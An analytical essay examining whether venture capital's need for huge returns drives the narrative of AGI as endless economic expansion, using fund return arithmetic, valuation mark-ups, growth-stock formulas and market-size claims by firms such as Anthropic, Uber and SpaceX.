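# How venture capital's need for growth may shape the story of transformative AI as endless expansion

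## The argument and the terms it uses

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares, expecting most of the companies to fail and hoping that one or two will become enormous. A great deal of it now goes to artificial intelligence: AI companies took 46.4 percent of the value of all venture deals in 2024, according to Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*. Over the same few years the heads of those companies, and many of their backers, have described AI as a technology that will soon do most human work, speed up science and set off economic growth with no obvious end. A loose group of critics thinks the money helps explain the talk. The argument runs as a chain:

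1. Venture funds need a few huge outcomes, because those few have to pay for all the failures.
2. Founders who want the money supply stories of matching size, and a machine that can do almost any job is about as large as a story gets.
3. Investors reward the stories with money, which raises the apparent worth of the companies and draws in more investors.
4. The stories reach the press, the public and government.
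5. Debate about the dangers of AI changes as a result, including which dangers people discuss and which laws they consider.

Each link needs its own evidence, because funds may well need huge outcomes, and founders may well oblige them, without much effect on legislators. Critics cite a case from Brussels as evidence for the later links. In November 2025 a group of scientists and AI scholars published a letter objecting that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had repeated technology executives' claims that AI would reach human reasoning by the following year. The signatories traced those claims to the executives' financial interests (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Why Tech Hype Is Rising*). *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026) describes a "political expectations bubble" in Washington about where future growth will come from. Von der Leyen's remark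 is decent evidence that the story reached government, but much weaker evidence about why she believed it.

The argument concerns why people tell the story of AI as endless expansion. It doesn't settle whether the story is true, because a founder can have a financial motive for saying something accurate.

### Funds, rounds and listings

A venture capital fund pools money from investors called limited partners, who include pension funds, university endowments, sovereign funds and wealthy families. A venture firm manages the pool, buys shares in young companies, and must return the money, with gains, within about ten years. The companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund profits only when it sells its shares for more than it paid. In *Venture capital is killing more value than it creates*, Catherine Bracy, who wrote a book about the industry, told adaml that investors own a piece of the company,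 which gains value as the company does. In theory this aligns them with the founders, but she argues that it leads them to demand "hyper maximalist growth at breakneck pace".

Startups raise money in rounds, often a year or two apart. In each round, investors agree on a price for a slice of the company, and that price implies a value for the whole, called its valuation. In October 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, so the new money corresponded to roughly 4 percent of the company. The price a small group agreed on for that slice raised the value, on paper, of every existing stake. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) reports that the company put its annualised revenue that year at $3.4 billion. The valuation was therefore about 46 times sales, which means investors were paying almost entirely for what they thought would happen later.

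A public listing is when a company's shares start trading on a stock exchange. Anyone can then buy them, including people who never chose the company but whose pensions are invested in index funds. For a venture fund, a listing is one of the two main ways to turn paper gains into cash; the other is to sell the startup to a larger firm. The pressure for growth continues after a listing because many technology shares are growth stocks, whose price depends mainly on investors expecting profits to keep rising for years. If investors stop expecting that, the price falls sharply.

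### AGI, transformative AI and hype

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do. Mark Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 paper to distinguish such a machine from the "expert systems" of the time, which followed hand-written rules in a single field. Definitions have since become more economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, tied the term to a system's capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. Critics read this test as an admission that the goal is profit. The companies may also have chosen it because a contract needs a test that lawyers can apply, and profit is easier to measure than intelligence.

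Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is defined by effects, so it differs from AGI. A system might transform the economy while remaining worse than people at many things, and AGI might spread slowly even if it matched people at everything. Pitches to investors tend to present the arrival of AGI and the transformation of the economy as one event, as does much of the criticism.

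Here, "hype" means bold claims about a technology's future that attract attention and money before anyone can check them. In everyday speech the word implies exaggeration, but under this definition the claims may be true. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) object to hype because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, hurries AI into one sector after another, and leaves the public little say over AI's direction. Their objection does not depend on whether the claims are accurate, so no technical breakthrough could refute it, but it also does not help a reader decide whether to expect one.

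### Who makes the argument

The shortest statement of the thesis comes from Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies. When Politico asked her in December 2023 which technology was most overhyped, she declined to pick one and answered that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype". Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* takes this reply as its starting point. Whittaker attributes hype to how the industry finances itself. On this view, more modest founders would change little, because investors would pass them over.

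Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist of technology in Catalonia, builds on that remark by describing a mechanism in which exaggeration raises valuations, and rising valuations attract more capital. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, makes a claim that is easier to check, that OpenAI has invoked AGI most often at crucial moments in its fundraising. The institute's own account, *The AGI Mythology*, adds that the promise of an AGI that is always about to arrive keeps money flowing into data centres and chips.

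Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, argues in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) that a share is a claim on future earnings, so when a company saturates its market and stops growing, investors cut its share price to a fraction of what it was. Executives who hold stock lose money, and the company can no longer buy rivals with its own highly priced shares. Managers of successful firms therefore need a new growth story, and the current one is that AI will replace workers. Willison (2025) quotes Doctorow's description of the deal as investors hear it, in which an employer fires you, keeps half your salary and pays the other half to the AI company.

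These critics disagree about whether growth should be compared to cancer. At *The Futurist Summit*, Whittaker said that large technology companies must report growth "every quarter forever", and called this "the definition of metastasis". *Cancer Capital* (Dash, 2026) is built on the same image, arguing that venture capital was meant to be a small, risky part of a healthy portfolio but became the default way to fund a new company. Doctorow thinks this language miseducates people. He argues that comparing growth to a tumour makes it sound like an ideology, when executives have rational, material reasons to chase it, and that governments can change those reasons.

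Whittaker's answer to Politico and Belsunces Gonçalves's mechanism concern private funds, while Doctorow's mechanism concerns listed companies. Much of the money behind AI comes from listed companies. Mocle cites an estimate that five large technology companies put $197 billion into AI infrastructure in 2024. Merchant quotes an OECD figure of $98 billion for worldwide venture investment in AI startups in 2023. The comparison is rough because the years and categories differ, but it suggests that "venture capital" is partly shorthand, and that an argument about funds alone would leave out a large part of the spending.

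Some critics come from finance. McNamee (2026), once an investor in Google and Facebook, regards the warnings of extinction as hype in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* and sees the financial bubble as the real danger. Others doubt the technology more than the finances. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, interviewer Jon Bateman separates people who think language models are a technical dead end from people who think the economics don't work; a reader can accept either view without the other.

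### Who defends the story

The defenders agree that AI will be transformative but agree on little else. Marc Andreessen campaigns for looser regulation so that technology can advance faster. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, which Merchant lists as the largest venture firm by assets, with $42 billion under management and stakes in twenty AI startups. Other investors defend the spending but not the prices. In December 2025, Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures and Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures discussed whether AI was a bubble. *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2025) sums up their answer as "bubbles are good for innovation". The idea is that a real technology still gets built even if investors overpay for it.

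Laboratory leaders have said similar things. Sources' *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. He compared the moment to the dot-com bubble, when smart people became overexcited about "a kernel of truth". Altman had some reason not to say this, because OpenAI depends on investors' enthusiasm.

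Some safety researchers also think the forecasts are sound but consider the prospect terrible. Nate Soares, who runs the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has kept warning that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, even after most of the public moved on. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, is about that loss of public attention. Soares and Andreessen want nearly opposite policies, yet both expect a great deal of the technology. The critics have to explain why, since only Andreessen has a financial stake in it.

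Miessler replies to Doctorow more bluntly in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*. He grants that such critics care about people but thinks they misjudge what AI can do and where it is heading. If he is right, they do harm by telling workers that they need not prepare.

### Selection, incentive and production

In May 2019 Altman told an audience of startup investors and founders that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it would. He said it had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When people laughed, he said he actually believed it.

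Critics use remarks like this to support three claims of quite different strength. The weakest, **selection**, is that investors fund people who already believe the story, so Altman was sincere and got funded because of it. A stronger claim, **incentive**, is that founders exaggerate to attract investment, so Altman believed something more modest than he said. The strongest, **production**, is that the story exists because companies need it to raise money. On this view, a company without revenue had to offer its investors an enormous future, whatever its founders believed. The remark is consistent with all three claims, as are most quotations from founders.

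Merchant considers sincerity "immaterial", since the talk helps sell the product either way. That seems right about sales, though sincerity does seem to matter when choosing a remedy. Stricter rules on what founders may tell investors would restrain people who exaggerate, but would do almost nothing about an industry of sincere believers whom investors picked for their beliefs.

Selection can shape the story even if every founder is honest. If a thousand founders hold a range of views and investors back the fifty most ambitious, the public will hear mainly from those fifty. The effect grows if money decides which companies survive, and O'Reilly's *AI Has an Uber Problem* argues that it does, with backing from the richest venture capitalists now counting for more than the best product. One could test for selection by comparing what funded founders wrote before they needed the money with the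 earlier writings of founders who failed to raise any. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That supports selection somewhat, though he was already running the startup incubator Y Combinator and was hardly disinterested. Some investors also seem to doubt the story. Fortune (2025) reported that Ali Ghodsi, who heads the data company Databricks, told a conference that venture capitalists privately say they are exhausted by the hype and talk of taking six months off.

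If incentives shape what people say about AGI, the same person should say different things to different audiences or at different times. Merchant's timeline partly fits this. OpenAI first made AGI central in its charter of April 2018, two months after it announced Elon Musk's departure and a search for new funders, and it put the term in a headline in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. But Merchant also notes that when Microsoft committed $10 billion in January 2023, the announcement did not mention AGI. The timing also has an innocent explanation. By OpenAI's account, its leaders concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year in computing power, and people who sincerely expected to build it would naturally mention it when raising that money. Private documents would be more useful evidence than press releases. If internal forecasts were consistently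 more modest than the pitch, that would be strong evidence that the pitch was shaded, whereas matching forecasts would cast serious doubt on the incentive claim.

Production is the hardest of the three to support, because versions of the story are older than the money now behind it. Many AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s predicted machines that could do anything a human could within a generation. The linguist Emily Bender replies, on KQED, that people have used the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money from the start, first from research grants, then from the Pentagon, and now from venture funds. John McCarthy's account supports hers, since he said in 1973 that he had invented the term while seeking money for a summer study in 1956. AI Now adds the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money seeking broad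 advances in AI. These cases support the general claim that funding research invites grand promises, but they count against the specific claim about venture capital, because much the same promises also attracted money from other funders.

A narrower version of the argument could survive, in which venture finance gave the old story its imminent date and its endless growth. One could test it by looking for people who tell that version of the story but gain nothing from rising valuations, and for forecasts of transformative AI that investors would rather not hear. At least one such forecast has circulated widely. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI agents disrupt the whole economy by 2028 and share prices fall as a result, and the newsletter *AI #157* judged that the scenario itself had moved the stock market. Citrini is not neutral, since it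 sells research to investors and gains from attention, but shareholders spread its scenario even though it predicted losses for them.

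## Why investors need very large outcomes

Venture firms raise money by setting a target return, which, together with the size of the fund, determines how large their successes have to be. Suppose a firm raises $1 billion and aims to return $3 billion to its limited partners. It charges them 2 percent a year for ten years, or $200 million, which leaves $800 million for buying shares. It also keeps 20 percent of the gains, so for the limited partners to gain $2 billion, the total gain has to be $2.5 billion. Including the original $1 billion, the fund must sell its shares for $3.5 billion, about 4.4 times what it invested.

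The companies must be worth much more than that, because the fund owns only part of each one. If it holds 10 percent of its companies when it sells, they must sell for $35 billion in total. A $10 billion fund on the same terms needs $350 billion. NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture firms, put the value of all US venture-backed exits (sales and listings) in 2025 at $217 billion. A fund has about ten years to sell its companies, so comparing its target with one year of exits gives only a sense of scale.

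These assumptions are fairly ordinary. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms and found that firms advertise an average multiple of 3.5 to their limited partners. The firms aim to own 23 percent of a company when they invest, but each later round shrinks that stake by creating new shares. If the company sells a fifth of itself in each of four later rounds, the stake falls to a little over 9 percent.

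Now suppose the $800 million goes into twenty companies at $40 million each. Ten fail completely, seven return twice the investment and two return five times. Those nineteen bring in $960 million. The twentieth has to bring in the remaining $2.54 billion, so if the fund owns 10 percent of it, the company has to sell for about $25 billion. A startup that sells for $500 million would make its founders rich, but the fund would collect only $50 million, or 1.4 percent of what it needs.

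This is why an investor can reasonably turn down a company that is nearly certain to be worth $500 million in favour of one that will probably be worth nothing. If the riskier company has a 2 percent chance of reaching $50 billion, a 10 percent stake in it is worth $100 million on average, twice as much as the same stake in the safer one. Larger funds need larger outcomes, and most of the money is now in large funds. According to NVCA, funds of $500 million or more took 78.1 percent of the $108.5 billion that US venture funds raised in the first nine months of 2026, though they made up only 6 percent of the funds that closed.

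### What funds actually earn

Gompers and colleagues asked investors how their past investments had turned out. Of the exits, 9 percent had returned more than ten times the money invested, 12 percent between five and ten times, and more than a third between two and five times. Another 19 percent had returned between one and two times, which is probably a loss once the years of waiting are counted, and 24 percent had lost money. These results are less lopsided than the usual picture of one success among many failures. However, the respondents were probably somewhat better than average, since they reported slightly more listings and fewer failures than a commercial database showed for the same firms.

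Counting exits also hides how much they differ in size. In the first quarter of 2026, two exits made up 81.2 percent of all US venture exit value, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). They were the cybersecurity company Wiz and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, though xAI's price came from a merger with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, rather than from an outside buyer. SpaceX then listed at $1.7 trillion, generating more value than all US venture-backed exits of the previous ten years combined (SiliconANGLE, 2026). PitchBook expects listings by OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to be of similar size, and notes that many venture investors own no part of any of the three companies.

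The returns of whole funds are harder to establish. 董, in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑*, a Chinese report on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast from September 2026, quotes Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, which invests in venture funds. He said that of 3,000 American venture firms he had looked at, only 20 had repeatedly tripled their investors' money, after fees, over twenty years. He also said the average fund of the past decade had returned between one and two times its investors' money, less than the stock market. Verdiyan once worked at Andreessen Horowitz and his firm invests with it, so he has an interest in the idea that only a few firms are worth investing in. Academic work cited by Gompers and colleagues found that the average venture fund had at least matched the S&P 500 index of large American companies for most starting years since 2004. That work dates from 2016, and both findings could be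 right for their periods.

Either way, most funds miss the target, and the industry's totals suggest they have to. US venture funds raised $67 billion in 2025, their lowest total in nine years. To triple that money for their investors on the terms above, they would have to collect about $235 billion. All venture-backed exits in 2025 totaled less than that, and funds own only part of the companies they sell. The industry as a whole can reach the target only with an exit on the scale of SpaceX, and then only the funds that own the company benefit.

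Investors offer a reason why AI should make the pattern more extreme. On the same podcast, David George, who runs Andreessen Horowitz's fund for later-stage companies, said too much money used to ruin a startup because it would hire a thousand people who got in each other's way. An AI company can instead spend the money on computing power, which directly improves the product. If he's right, the largest companies will pull further ahead as they raise more, and it is sensible for investors to look for very large companies. George has money in some of those companies, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating.

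### How investors say they choose

When Gompers and colleagues asked venture capital firms for the most important factor in choosing an investment, 47 percent named the founders and managers, 13 percent the product and only 8 percent the market. From the arithmetic alone, one might expect more of them to look first at how big a company's market could become. The answers varied somewhat in the direction that the critics' argument would predict. Firms in California put the market first three times as often as firms elsewhere in the United States (15 percent against 5), and large funds did so about twice as often as small ones.

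Investors gave these reasons themselves, and people don't always know why they make the decisions they do. An investor who says she backs exceptional founders may partly be responding to how large a future they describe. Financial forecasts do little to constrain the decision, which leaves room for this influence. A fifth of firms, and almost a third of early-stage investors, didn't forecast a company's cash flows. Of the companies that had projections, 28 percent met them. Forty-four percent of firms said they often decided by gut feeling.

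The survey ran from November 2015 to March 2016, according to NBER's *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016), a digest of the working paper. It is therefore useful evidence that investors sought large multiples before the AI boom. Early-stage investors who set a required multiple wanted 7.5 times their money on average. The survey can't show that investors in AI companies today still put the team ahead of the market.

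### Fees and mark-ups

A 2 percent fee pays a venture firm $20 million a year on a $1 billion fund and $200 million a year on a $10 billion fund, whether or not any of its companies succeed. With the flat fee assumed above, a $10 billion fund that only returns its investors' money earns the firm $2 billion. A $1 billion fund that triples its investors' money earns the firm $700 million from fees and its share of the gains. A manager therefore has a good reason to raise the largest fund that limited partners will tolerate, and a larger fund needs larger outcomes to look successful.

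Firms generally raise their next fund before the last one has sold most of its companies, so limited partners have to judge them partly on paper gains, which are currently large. In the third quarter of 2026, NVCA counted 992 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, together worth $5.7 trillion. Only 18 companies went public that quarter.

When a company raises a new round at a higher price, earlier investors can mark up their stakes and record paper gains. In spring 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion before the new money and $965 billion after it. Three months earlier, its valuation before new money was $350 billion. PitchBook notes that investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion, and that the headline valuation usually reflects the highest price in a round, which not every investor pays.

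Headline valuations also tend to be too high because they price every share the same, even when some carry better terms. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, on the condition that she gets her money back before anyone else does. The headline valuation is $1 billion, ten times what she paid. But the other shares don't come with that right, so each is worth less than hers, and the whole company is worth less than $1 billion. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) read the legal filings of 135 American unicorns and priced each class of share separately. The reported valuations averaged 48 percent above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double those estimates.

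In an earlier version of the study, which put the average overstatement at 50 percent, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14 percent of the companies guaranteed recent investors a return at listing, 24 percent let them veto a listing below a certain price, and 32 percent put them ahead of all other investors. Once the valuations were corrected, 65 of the 135 companies were no longer unicorns. Ordinary contract terms and a crude way of multiplying produce the overstatement, so it doesn't require anyone to lie. It is also far too small to explain why a company's price would more than double in three months.

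More than 90 percent of the venture investors in the Gompers survey thought unicorns were overvalued, and those who had invested in one were just as likely to think so as those who hadn't. Gompers and colleagues call it a puzzle that investors keep buying. They might do so because they have an incentive to show paper gains. The power law might also explain it, since an investor who thinks a price is 50 percent too high could still pay it for a small chance at fifty times the money. In either case, investors can back a growth narrative without quite believing the valuation that comes with it. This matters for the critics' argument because high prices are then poor evidence of what investors privately expect.

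Paper gains can also become outdated. Existing shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 now sell between investors at a 59.1 percent discount, according to Dina (2026) in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. A fund that still valued such a stake at $100 million might get about $41 million for it.

When a mark-up holds, the next buyer needs a larger exit to earn the same multiple. The late-stage investors in the Gompers survey required 3.2 times their money on average. To earn that multiple, someone who bought Anthropic shares at the $965 billion valuation would need the company to be worth about $3.1 trillion, or more if it issued new shares in the meantime. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) argues more generally that high entry prices leave late-stage investors needing exceptionally large exits. It also found that the typical late-stage AI company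 was valued at roughly three times as much as its non-AI peers.

### Why growth still matters after a listing

Once a fund has sold its shares, it no longer needs the company to grow, but the people who bought them do. The constant-growth formula shows how much of a share's price can rest on that expectation:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors insist on earning each year for tying up their money and taking on risk. Suppose it's 9 percent, and a company will pay out $1 per share next year. If investors expect the payout to grow by 2 percent a year, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.02), or about $14. If they expect 6 percent, it's worth 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.06), or about $33. The formula adds up every future payout after discounting each one by 9 percent for each year of waiting. With 6 percent growth, the $1 due in a year is worth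 1 ÷ 1.09 dollars today, the $1.06 due a year later is worth 1.06 ÷ 1.09², and so on. Each term is smaller than the one before by the same proportion, so the endless sum is finite, about $33.

Small changes in expected growth have large effects on a share's value when growth is close to the required return. At 8 percent growth the same share is worth $100, and at 9 percent the formula gives no finite price. The formula assumes that growth continues forever, but a company can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. A company that makes up 1 percent of an economy and grows by 6 percent a year, while the economy grows by 4 percent, would be the entire economy in about 240 years. Analysts therefore usually forecast a period of fast growth and apply the formula only to the slower years that follow.

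Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note, ran this calculation backwards from the $965 billion valuation and found that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion in free cash flow (cash left after costs and investment) in 2030. With a required return of 12 percent and lasting growth of 3 percent, a company is worth about 11 times next year's cash flow, so Anthropic would be worth $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion at the start of 2030. Discounted at 12 percent a year, that is roughly $0.9 trillion to $1 trillion in mid-2026. At the profit margins Rolfes considers realistic, the company would need yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. That is roughly seven to nine times the $50 billion annual rate it expected to reach by the end of June 2026, and no software company has sustained such growth at that size.

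Even a price near $1 trillion requires only about four years of extraordinary growth and then 3 percent a year, a rate many economies manage once inflation is included. This is a problem for a simple version of the thesis about endless expansion. Investors need a story of very large growth very soon, but this valuation allows growth to slow afterwards.

The price was based on sales as well as a story. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $47 billion in late May 2026. Investors were paying about 20 times sales, less than half the multiple they had paid for OpenAI in October 2024. Rolfes warns that the revenue figure makes the company look somewhat better than it is, partly because it includes the full amount that customers pay to cloud companies reselling its models. The forecast could also fail if gross margins,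 the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the service, stayed low. Rolfes estimates that the company would be worth $180 billion to $290 billion if they stayed below 35 percent.

Growth by itself doesn't make a company more valuable, because companies usually have to pay for it. If a company earns $100 a year and never grows, it can pay out everything it earns, and investors who again require a 9 percent annual return would value it at $1,111. To grow by 6 percent a year, it has to reinvest some of its earnings, and the amount depends on how much its new projects earn.

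| Return on new projects | Earnings reinvested | Next year's payout | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 86% | $14 | $476 |
| 9% | 67% | $33 | $1,111 |
| 18% | 33% | $67 | $2,222 |

At a 9 percent return on new projects, growth adds nothing, and at 7 percent it destroys more than half of the company's value. A listed company that puts its profits into data centres therefore has to persuade shareholders that the spending will earn a high return, as well as that demand will be large. Shareholders don't always agree. *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026) reported that worry about data-centre spending pushed down listed AI shares in October 2026, while venture capitalists kept investing.

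### Doctorow on companies that stop growing

Doctorow's argument about technology companies that have saturated their markets is largely an application of the formula. If investors expect a company's payouts to grow by 6 percent a year and then lower that forecast to 2 percent, the share price falls by 57 percent, even though next year's payout hasn't changed. In his interview with Salon, he described a larger loss, with shares revalued at "a tiny fraction" of their former price. That can happen, but only to companies that investors expected to grow very quickly. If the forecast fell from 8 percent to 2 percent, the share price would fall by 86 percent.

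He says managers can buy rivals with shares they create "by typing zeros into a spreadsheet". SpaceX did something like this when it agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old maker of coding tools, for $60 billion in stock. The shares aren't quite free, since each new one reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. Paying with them is a bargain only if they're priced above what they're worth. This gives managers a motive that the formula leaves out, which is to keep the shares overpriced.

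Doctorow's 2026 book applies the argument to General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving unit, whose cars needed remote engineers to help steer them. In a passage quoted in *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, he calls Cruise a gamble that investors would reclassify a "tired old 'mature' car company" as a technology firm. They would then accept a higher price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by annual profit per share. With more valuable shares, GM could hire engineers and buy startups until it became a technology company. If the gamble failed, insiders could still have sold their shares at a high price. The example is good because investors' belief in the story could have helped make it true. It is weaker as evidence of motive, since a car company that sincerely expected self-driving cars to arrive would also have had good reason to invest in them.

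A blogger at neonvagabond.xyz agrees with Cory Doctorow that AI is a bubble but disputes much of the rest of his economics. *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow* points out that Google, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses and would survive a crash. The post also argues that selling access to models is profitable in itself, citing figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that imply a margin of about 80 percent over the cost of the chips. On this view, OpenAI's loss of about $5 billion in 2024 looks manageable, because the company could have covered it by earning $10 a year from each of its roughly 500 million monthly users, for instance through advertising.

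More recent numbers fall between the two positions. Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and projected 56 cents for the second, according to Rolfes. That implies gross margins of about 29 and 44 percent. These margins are well short of 80 percent, though the DeepSeek figure counts only the cost of chips, and they don't suggest a business that can never make money. Over its lifetime, however, Anthropic had not yet produced any free cash flow from the $126.8 billion it had raised.

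The reply does not address the pricing of growth stocks, and one of its points supports Doctorow. It says the large firms are spending on AI because they have a great deal of money and want to put it to use, which is close to his picture of mature companies looking for their next source of growth. Even if AI turns out to be profitable, his account of why executives talk about it could still be correct.

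### The search for growth after 2022

Merchant explains why investors were receptive when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Interest rates near zero had made money easy to raise in the 2010s, and investors had grown used to companies such as Uber and WeWork, which lost money every year and promised to become enormous. Then rates rose and investment slowed. The industry hadn't produced a hit on the scale of the iPhone or Facebook for more than a decade. Cryptocurrency, Web3 (a proposed web built on the same technology) and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) had failed one after another, and technology companies laid off workers in waves in 2022 and 2023.

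Merchant dates the rise in interest rates from December 2015, which is too early, but his account otherwise fits PitchBook's figures well. US venture investment grew from $83.7 billion in 2016 to $176.1 billion in 2020, so the first round of increases did little visible harm. The Federal Reserve cut rates back to near zero in March 2020, and venture investment reached $358.6 billion in 2021. The Fed began raising rates again in March 2022, and by 2023 investment had fallen by more than half, to $166.2 billion.

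The constant-growth formula suggests why higher interest rates would lead investors to look for a story of faster growth. When safe government bonds pay more, investors require a higher return from shares too. If the required return rises from 9 to 10 percent, a share with 2 percent growth falls from about $14 to $12.50, a loss of an eighth. A share with 6 percent growth falls from $33 to $25, a loss of a quarter. For the second share to keep its old price, investors would have to expect 7 percent growth.

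That helps explain why investors were looking for vast growth, but not why they settled on AI. Crypto and the metaverse also came with promises of vast growth, and those promises faded even though investors badly needed them to be true. Venture investment didn't recover immediately after ChatGPT's release either. In the US, 2023 was its weakest year since 2019. The recovery came in 2024 and 2025, by which time AI companies had paying customers.

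AI's share of venture funding has risen steeply since then. AI companies took almost two thirds of the world's venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Reuters put the same measure at about 46 percent a year earlier. In the United States, NVCA puts AI's share of deal value at 50.9 percent in 2024, 65.4 percent in 2025 and 82.7 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The level depends heavily on what counts as an AI company. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) gives a global share of just over a quarter for 2025, up from 15 percent in 2024 but well below Crunchbase's 46 percent for the third quarter of 2025.

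In the United States, most of the money for AI seems to have come on top of what investors were already spending, rather than at the expense of other companies. Investment outside AI was about $106 billion in 2024, $111 billion in 2025 and $89 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is a slightly faster pace than before. Some companies may also have relabelled themselves as AI companies, in which case the rest of the market did better than these figures suggest.

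Venture funds can't have supplied all of the money either. US venture deals came to $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly five times what US venture funds raised in the same period. The funds had money left from earlier years, but much of the difference must have come from other investors. Rolfes names Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest shareholders, and neither has limited partners to repay within ten years. A fund's arithmetic explains well how a venture firm picks among young startups, but the pricing of growth stocks and the ambitions of a few very rich companies probably explain more about a $65 billion round.

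## How founders turn transformative AI into a market size and a valuation

A founder who wants venture money has to show that the company could grow large enough to matter to the fund. Founders usually do this by estimating the company's total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every sale in its market. The $1 billion fund described earlier needed one of its companies to sell for about $25 billion. If buyers pay five times yearly sales, that company needs sales of $5 billion, and a founder who expects to win a tenth of the market has to name a market of at least $50 billion. A market of $2 billion would be too small, because even a monopoly would sell for only $10 billion.

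Founders have little control over the multiple that buyers pay, and few investors would believe a plan to win 80 percent of a market. But founders have much more freedom to define the market.

### From software budgets to wages

Suppose a firm employs 100 accountants and spends $80,000 a year on wages and $2,000 a year on software for each. A company that sells better accounting software can compete for the $200,000 software budget. A company whose AI does the accounting can instead count the $8 million wage bill as its potential market, which is forty times as much, even if the two products are nearly the same today.

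Alex Brunicki, co-founder of the venture firm Backed VC, explained the reasoning to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*. Older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them. But if a model writes code from start to finish, he said, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

Counting wages instead of software spending enlarges the market about as much for the world as for the imaginary firm. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). When Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, launched in April 2025, its founders called its potential market "absurdly large" because American workers earn about $18 trillion a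 year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. The company itself sells a much narrower product, simulated workplaces in which AI developers train their models, so its actual customers are a handful of laboratories.

Mechanize also offers limited evidence on whether founders adopt such views to raise money. Two of its founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argued in a 2023 paper that AI able to replace workers could plausibly speed up economic growth many times over. They had no company to fund at the time, though they worked at a research institute that studies AI progress. Their case fits the selection claim better than the idea that founders exaggerate to win over investors.

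Uber widened its market in a similar way before AI companies did. When it went public in 2019, it claimed a $6 trillion market by valuing every mile travelled by private car and public transport, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* (2026). WeWork, which rented out shared offices, cited $3 trillion in an offering that it abandoned. Uber's 2024 revenue was $44 billion, less than 1 percent of the market it had named, but in autumn 2025 its shares traded at about twice their offering price. A company can reward its investors while winning little of its claimed market, and Uber's figure was nearly useless for predicting either its revenue or its share price.

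### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

In the prospectus it filed for its listing in May 2026, SpaceX claimed "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) breaks down this market, which covers the whole world except China and Russia.

| Part of the claimed market | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
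| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $0.76 trillion |
| Digital advertising | $0.6 trillion |
| Space | $0.37 trillion |

SpaceX counts advertising as part of AI, which brings the AI total to $26.5 trillion. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) points out that this is 93 percent of the total market the company claims. Without the first line, that total falls to $5.8 trillion, slightly less than the market Uber claimed.

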